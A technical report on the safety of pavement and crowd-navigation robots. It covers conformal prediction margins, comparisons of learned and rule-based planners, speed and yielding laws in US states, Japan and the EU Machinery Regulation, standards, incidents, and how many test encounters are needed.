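(99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90

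so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 m, the robot treats each person as 0.4 m wider on every side.

If the new encounter is like the old ones, the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. The engineer doesn't need to know how the predictor works or what distribution the errors follow, so the method applies to a neural network as well as to a constant-velocity model.

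But the 90% applies to one person at one moment. Huang and colleagues planned around ten people for five time steps, which makes 50 forecasts, and allowed each a 5% chance of exceeding its margin. Those chances add up to 250%, so their lower bound on the probability that the robot avoids everyone throughout is −150%, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 90% for all 50 together this way would require limiting each forecast to a 0.2% chance of failure. The engineer would need at least 499 past errors, and with exactly 499, the margin would be the largest of them.

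The guarantee also requires new encounters to resemble the earlier ones, and the robot's own behaviour can make them differ. If the errors were measured in recordings of people without a robot, the margin may be too small once a robot makes people swerve. If the engineer then widens the margin, the robot takes different paths, people react differently, and the errors change again.

Huang and colleagues deal with this by simulating how people would respond to the robot's plan, calculating a margin from those simulations, then replanning and repeating the process. Their margins contained a person's whole path over the next five steps 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a fixed margin calibrated without a robot. However, the higher coverage didn't reduce collisions. The robot succeeded in 98 of 100 runs with the new method and 99 with the fixed margin. ORCA controlled the people in both the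 calibration simulations and the test, so real people could behave differently.

### Margins that adapt

An adaptive version changes the margin as the robot drives. For a 90% target, it might widen the margin by 9 cm after each prediction error that exceeds it and narrow it by 1 cm after each one that doesn't. The margin settles where one error in ten exceeds it, even if people's behaviour has changed since training. But this controls only the long-run average, and errors that exceed the margin can still occur close together.

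This happened in Li and colleagues' simulations. They sent a fast stream of people across the robot's route, a situation not included in its policy's training. An existing adaptive method drew a circle around each forecast position that was meant to include the person 90% of the time. After 10 steps the circles included 88% of people, but after 40 steps, about 10 seconds into the run, they included only 52%. Coverage was back to 91% by step 80, but a robot could easily hit someone in between. Part of the shortfall came from a 1 m cap on the margin, which the researchers had set to keep the robot moving.

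Their own method uses ellipses, because forecasts tend to be wrong in a particular direction, such as along a person's path. At step 40, the ellipses contained 74% of people. They also covered 60% less floor on average, leaving the robot more room.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to avoid these margins by penalizing it for entering them. Li and colleagues compared this policy with ORCA and with the circle-based policy from *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the share of 1,250 simulated runs that ended in a collision.

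| Crowd | ORCA | Yao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 31% | 3% | 2% |
| Stream crossing the robot's route | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| Streams merging into its route | 43% | 20% | 13% |
| Three quarters of people speed up | 51% | 30% | 24% |

The learned policies collided less than ORCA in every crowd, but the newer one still hit someone in about a fifth of runs in the crossing stream. ORCA collided in 30% of its runs there and ran out of time in another 54%, so its collision rate alone understates how badly it did. Yao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method reduces the damage from unfamiliar crowds but doesn't eliminate it. In their tests, constant-velocity prediction did almost as well as a neural network when both used an adaptive margin, so a good margin may make up for a simple predictor.

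Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, are unusually clear about what their guarantee leaves out. Their planner first makes a plan, then checks it against adaptive margins. If the plan fails, the robot tries a few alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none of those passes either, it brakes and records that it had no certified action. They prove that the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to someone is at most the sum of

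- the chosen miss rate for the margins, such as 10%
- a start-up term that shrinks over time
- the share of steps in which the robot failed to track someone nearby
- the share of steps with no certified action

If the robot lost track of someone in 3% of steps and had no certified action in 5%, the bound would be 18% plus the start-up term. Increasing the number of decisions from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces that term by only about a quarter.

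In simulation, Guo and colleagues' robot took 39 seconds on average to get through eight people walking toward it. An older adaptive method, which treated the margins as hard limits, took 102 seconds and never succeeded within the time allowed. With 12 people, the new robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. Each setting had only ten runs, so 10% is a single collision. In one setting with eight people, the collision rate was 10% in the main comparison and 20% in another table. The team also demonstrated the planner on a real four-legged robot.

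### What each guarantee buys

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest before any contact | A limit on people's speed, working brakes, and sensors that detect everyone in range | Low speed near people, and freezing in crowds |
| ORCA | No contact for a set time | Everyone follows ORCA, exact positions and velocities, and enough room | Little computing, but no promise once someone stops cooperating |
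| SICNav | The plan keeps its distance from predicted people | People react as ORCA predicts, and the planner doesn't have to break its limits | Heavy computing, so it models few people as reacting |
| Control barrier function | The robot stays within a defined safe set | An accurate model of how the robot and people move, and a permitted command at every moment | The filter slows or reverses the robot, sometimes needlessly |
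| Conformal prediction, fixed margin | A chosen share of forecast errors, such as 90% | New encounters resemble the old ones | Calibration data, and very wide margins if the promise has to cover a whole crowd |
| Conformal prediction, adaptive margin | The average share of errors over a long run | A long enough run, and no cap on the margin | Misses that cluster when the crowd changes, or margins that leave no way through |

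None of these guarantees covers comfort or politeness. In the familiar crowd, Li and colleagues' robot collided slightly less often than Yao and colleagues', but it spent more of its time in places where people were about to walk (4.3% compared with 3.1%) and came closer to them while there. An engineer could set a larger minimum distance in any of these methods, but people don't always prefer the robot that stays farthest away, as Trepella and colleagues found in their narrow turn.

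## Law, standards and the record of robots on pavements

Lawmakers have allowed robots on pavements without requiring proof that they will never hit anyone. Their laws usually set a top speed, require the robot to give way to pedestrians and hold a company responsible for it. A company can meet these requirements with either hand-written rules or a learned policy, because they concern the robot's movement rather than its software. From January 2027, however, European product law will single out safety functions that learn.

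### Speed limits

A speed limit is about the easiest legal rule to build into a robot, because an engineer can set it in the motor controller, where no learned policy can exceed it. But legislators have set very different limits. Delivery robots may travel at 6 km/h on Japanese pavements, according to the country's economy ministry, METI, and at 6 mph in pedestrian areas under the Iowa Code's *Areas of operation* (2023). The limit is 10 mph under the North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 20-175.16* and the D.C. Code's *Personal delivery device operation*. Pennsylvania allows 12 mph, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

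The table applies these limits to a robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², as in the earlier stopping examples.

| Place | Limit | Stopping distance | Gap needed, person walking toward it at 1.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6 km/h (1.7 m/s) | 1.2 m | 2.7 m |
| Iowa | 6 mph (2.7 m/s) | 2.6 m | 4.7 m |
| North Carolina, Washington, D.C. | 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 6.3 m | 9.6 m |
| Pennsylvania | 12 mph (5.4 m/s) | 8.8 m | 12.7 m |

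A robot can obey any of these speed limits and still be going too fast near people, so its planner has to set a lower speed there. Weight limits vary even more. An empty robot in Washington, D.C. must weigh less than 50 lb (23 kg), while Pennsylvania allows 550 lb (250 kg). If each were travelling at its local speed limit, the heaviest robot allowed in Pennsylvania would have about 16 times the kinetic energy of the heaviest empty one allowed in Washington.

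### What "yield" asks of a robot

Georgia law has both a precise rule and a vague one for delivery robots. The Georgia Code's *Avoiding Collisions; Yielding the Right of Way; Warning of Approach* (2022) requires a robot to make a sound when it comes within six feet of someone on foot. A program can check that, although six feet is not much warning. A robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking toward it at 1.3 m/s would meet 0.8 seconds later. The operator must also yield to people on foot and "exercise due care to avoid colliding with" them, but no sensor measures due care.

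Suppose a robot 0.6 m long is about to cross the path of someone leaving a shop. Its front is 1.5 m from the strip of pavement, 0.6 m wide, that the person will walk along. At 1 m/s, the robot needs 2.7 seconds to get completely clear of the strip. The person is 4 m away and walking at 1.3 m/s, so they will arrive after 3.1 seconds. An engineer could turn "yield" into at least three different rules:

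- *Don't touch anyone.* The robot goes, and clears the strip 0.4 seconds before the person arrives.
- *Don't make anyone change speed or direction.* The robot waits, because most people would slow down for a machine crossing half a metre in front of them.
- *Stop when anyone comes within 2 m.* The robot sets off, detects the person at 2 m when it has just reached the strip, and comes to rest across their path.

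The last rule is the simplest to write and check, and it produces the worst result. The other two depend on a forecast. If the person speeds up to 1.6 m/s, they reach the robot's path after 2.5 seconds, while the robot is still in the way.

Stopping can also break the law. Under the Iowa Code's *Section 321O.4* (2024), the operator must ensure that the robot doesn't obstruct pedestrians' right-of-way. A robot that stopped beside the wall in the corridor at the start of this report would still block half of the pair's path. The New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* are more lenient, and forbid robots only to "unreasonably interfere" with pedestrians.

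A court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, but a robot has only a fraction of a second to act, so someone has to define in advance what counts as yielding. An engineer can set thresholds, or a developer can train a model on encounters that people have labelled as yielding or not yielding. The wording of these statutes fits either method and leaves the company to choose the thresholds or the labellers.

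### The person at the other end of the connection

In Iowa, an agent of the company has to monitor *or* control the robot. An employee watching a wall of screens might satisfy that.

Japan's requirements are stricter. According to Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024), a circular to its officers, "remote operation" requires the operator to be able to drive the robot forwards and backwards, change its speed and turn it. A remote stop button alone isn't enough. The robot may still use an automatic system to avoid collisions.

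METI's *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, an official summary of the amended Road Traffic Act, lists the other duties. Robots must "yield their path to pedestrians". The company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before using the robots, and each robot needs an emergency stop button within easy reach from the front and back. Police officers may stop or move a robot.

In Osaka, a company gives notice a week before operating a robot on the street. According to Osaka Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の届出要領について*, it encloses proof that the robot has passed a safety review by a body such as the Robot Delivery Association, or other documents on its construction and performance. Under Saitama Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作を行う者に対する指示の基準等*, officers can tell the remote operator to correct a violation they see happening. If a robot is blocking a kerb ramp, for example, an officer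 can respond without knowing whether a written rule or a neural network put it there.

A remote driver can free a stuck robot but can't do much about a sudden encounter. With a half-second video delay and a one-second reaction time, a robot travelling at Japan's speed limit moves 2.5 m before the driver responds. The onboard software therefore has to handle sudden encounters, even when a remote driver is watching.

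### Safety functions that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive. It covers robots as products, and its requirements for a learned model depend on whether the model performs a *safety function*. A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

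A neural network that detects people and triggers the emergency stop performs a safety function, but one that chooses which side to pass on probably doesn't, as long as a separate system stops the robot in time whatever the network chooses. European law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to build the combined system described earlier, in which a learned model operates within fixed limits.

The EU machinery regulation has two categories for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. An outside body has to assess products in both categories, and in four others, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. For a conventional person detector, a manufacturer that follows the recognised standards can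 do the assessment itself.

Lawmakers did not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, pointed out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common systems whose training ends before sale. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could sell a robot whose person detector no longer learns and avoid both categories, even if the detector regularly missed wheelchairs.

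The regulation also sets requirements for control systems:

- The manufacturer fixes the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and the space defined for its movement.
- People must be able to correct such a machine at all times.
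- Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

These requirements allow learning but restrict what a model can change, such as the maximum speed in Chen, Li and colleagues' planner. The data that must be recorded serve only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms. This provision gives a person knocked over by a robot no right to the data.

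One clause comes close to social compliance. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine should "respond to people adequately and appropriately" and communicate what it is going to do and why. But that explanation is for its operators, meaning the people who install, run, maintain or move it, and not for passers-by. The word "appropriately" also requires at least as much interpretation as "yield".

Under the European regulation, a pavement robot must carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, because it can't work inside a fence. Its remote supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position. Japan, by contrast, requires the remote operator to be able to drive the robot. In Europe, a company that wanted staff to steer a robot past a parked van would probably need a separate remote-control mode, which has to meet other requirements.

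Machinery had been due to come directly under the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act, but the EU changed this in July 2026 with an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. So for up to a year and a half after January 2027, companies will sell robots under the general requirements above while officials work out the detailed ones for AI.

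### Standards for parts that break

Engineers usually show that a product meets such requirements by following technical standards. The best-known standard for robots among people is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, machines that support a person's body and machines that carry people. A pavement delivery robot doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, and ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally.

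Under ISO 13482, a manufacturer lists the hazards, including collisions, and removes those it can by design. It adds protective measures for the rest and warns users about any remaining risk. It also has to show that the safety-related parts of the control system are reliable enough. Engineers grade this reliability with *performance levels*. At level d, for example, the chance of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour of use.

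This way of counting works well for a relay that sticks or a scanner that stops sending data. But a network can overlook a woman in a wheelchair without any part being broken, because the fault lies in what it learned. A written rule can also fail without a broken part if an engineer sets its threshold badly, but the threshold can be inspected. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, points to ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The report describes risk factors and methods, but it is guidance and doesn't give manufacturers requirements to certify against.

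### Incidents without explanations

On Monday 31 August 2026, a woman out for a run in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking the pavement (ABC7 Chicago, *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). Coco apologised and attributed the cluster to a deployment error that made several robots reroute at the same time as they left their station for the day (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

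That explanation fits several causes. A dispatcher's written rule might have sent every robot down the same street, somebody might have loaded the wrong map, or learned planners might have kept waiting for one another. Coco's statement doesn't show which one occurred, so the incident isn't evidence for either rules or learning.

*Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (Next City, 2026) describes robots smashing into glass bus shelters and getting stuck in snow. Two robots met on a Miami pavement and blocked each other until one backed out. Critics say that robots block pedestrians, especially people in wheelchairs. The article gives no technical cause for any of these problems and no count of the wheelchair users affected.

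Much of the article's background comes from pilots in four cities in 2021, which the Knight Autonomous Vehicle Initiative described in an August 2022 report. Urbanism Next, a University of Oregon centre, worked with the initiative on the study, according to Streetsblog USA's *Talking Headways Podcast* (2022). Camron Bridgford, who worked on the pilots, told Next City that the biggest structural barriers were missing pavements, poor kerb ramps and bad maintenance. A better planner, whether learned or rule-based, would not fix these problems.

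### Numbers without a denominator

Serve Robotics says its fleet has made more than 100,000 deliveries and gathered "millions of miles" of navigation data, according to Roads & Bridges' *Your Burrito Robot Might Be Mapping the Future of City Sidewalks*. Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, recorded about 35,000 observations of pavement conditions last year. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge told Next City that complaints were infrequent, with an occasional one from somebody a robot had "treated brusquely".

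None of these is a collision rate. If two cities each receive ten complaints in a year, but robots drove 5,000 km in one and 500,000 km in the other, complaints per kilometre differ by a factor of a hundred.

Complaint records also leave out people who have a problem but don't report it. Someone in a wheelchair who meets a robot on a narrow pavement may turn back, and a visitor may not know whom to call. New Hampshire requires a plate with the operator's name, contact details and a device number, which helps a little with knowing whom to call.

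Cities could already fill in part of the missing record. More of them now require companies to share location data in a common format, the Mobility Data Specification, and anyone with complete location records can calculate how far the robots travel. Cities would also need a record of every contact with a person, every call for remote help and every time a robot blocked someone's way, with an independent body checking a sample against the video. So far, the data that companies advertise mostly cover cracked paving and missing ramps, which is useful to a city but doesn't show how the robots behave.

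### What cities have decided

Cities have had to act without those figures. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2024) found that Californian cities had tried banning robots, permitting them and working with the companies. Washington, D.C. bars them from its central business district. Chicago residents started a petition to pause the robots, Block Club Chicago reported in *Delivery robots take over Chicago sidewalks* (2025).

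Other places are still introducing robots. Avride began mapping part of Arlington, Virginia, in April 2026 (Egitto, 2026, *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington*). Operators there must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. Hoboken ran a two-month summer pilot in which robots recorded how accessible its pavements were, the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports.

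West Hollywood's approach suits learned behaviour best. Its new contract penalises the company when a robot leaves its permitted area or violates the Americans with Disabilities Act, the federal law on access for disabled people. The boundary is an explicit rule that any robot can follow. The access penalty depends on what happens to people, so the company can use any software but is penalised if the result is bad. This works only if the city learns of the violations.

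Companies also make rules that outsiders can't check. David Rodriguez, a co-founder of Robot.com, told Next City that robots shouldn't use a pavement too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair user, but declined to give a minimum width. A minimum is easy to calculate. Japan allows robots up to 0.7 m wide, a limit it took from its rules for electric wheelchairs. A robot and a wheelchair that are each 0.7 m wide need 1.4 m to pass with no gap between them, or 1.7 m with a gap of 0.3 m.

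### Which parts are learned, and when people step in

An outsider would need to know which part of the robot made the decision before using an incident as evidence about rules or learning. Companies such as Serve and Avride disclose only the outlines described earlier, in which learned models work alongside written rules.

The useful figure would be how often staff step in, which Samavi and colleagues published for their campus robot in Munich. Delivery totals can't substitute for it, because a hundred thousand deliveries with a takeover on every street would be evidence about the staff as much as the software.

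### Tracing a fault or testing for it

Supporters of explicit rules argue that accountability requires being able to trace why a robot acted as it did. Suppose a robot stops on a kerb ramp and a wheelchair user can't get off the road. If the robot was following a rule to stop whenever a person came within a metre, an engineer can find that rule in the log and add an exception for ramps, whereas a learned policy's log contains no such rule.

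In Utah, a person injured by a robot can pursue the company for compensation without showing which kind of software failed. The state's statute, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, makes a company responsible for violations by the people who operate its robots and for other circumstances, including technological ones. Tracing the software failure matters more for preventing the next incident.

Supporters of learning reply that developers can test a learned policy statistically. They can replay the ramp scene a thousand times with the wheelchair, the kerb or the light changed to find out which affects the robot's choice, then retrain the policy with added examples and test again. A written rule that looks sensible also needs this kind of test, since the robot that stopped in the pedestrian's path was obeying the 2 m rule.

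The difficulty is the amount of testing. Suppose a city wants 95% confidence that a robot blocks wheelchair users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 encounters would be

0.999^3000 = 0.05

so the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a single failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,700. If each of 50 robots meets one wheelchair user a day, a perfect record takes 60 days. A company that retrains its policy every month never gets there, because each version has only 1,500 encounters before the next replaces it. Simulation and replayed recordings can fill part of the gap, but the people in them may not react as real ones would.

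The effects of changing one written rule are easier to limit than those of retraining a learned model. If a new exception applies only on kerb ramps, an engineer can show that the robot behaves as before everywhere else, so the old evidence is still valid there. This advantage is smaller when the rule relies on a learned detector to recognise the ramp or a wheelchair, because retraining the detector can change when the rule applies.

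Traceability also does little for the public if only the company can trace what happened. When Tesla disabled the function that let its cars roll through stop signs, it had to file a report stating what the function did, under which conditions and since when. After the robots blocked the pavement in Chicago, the public got a short statement about a deployment error.
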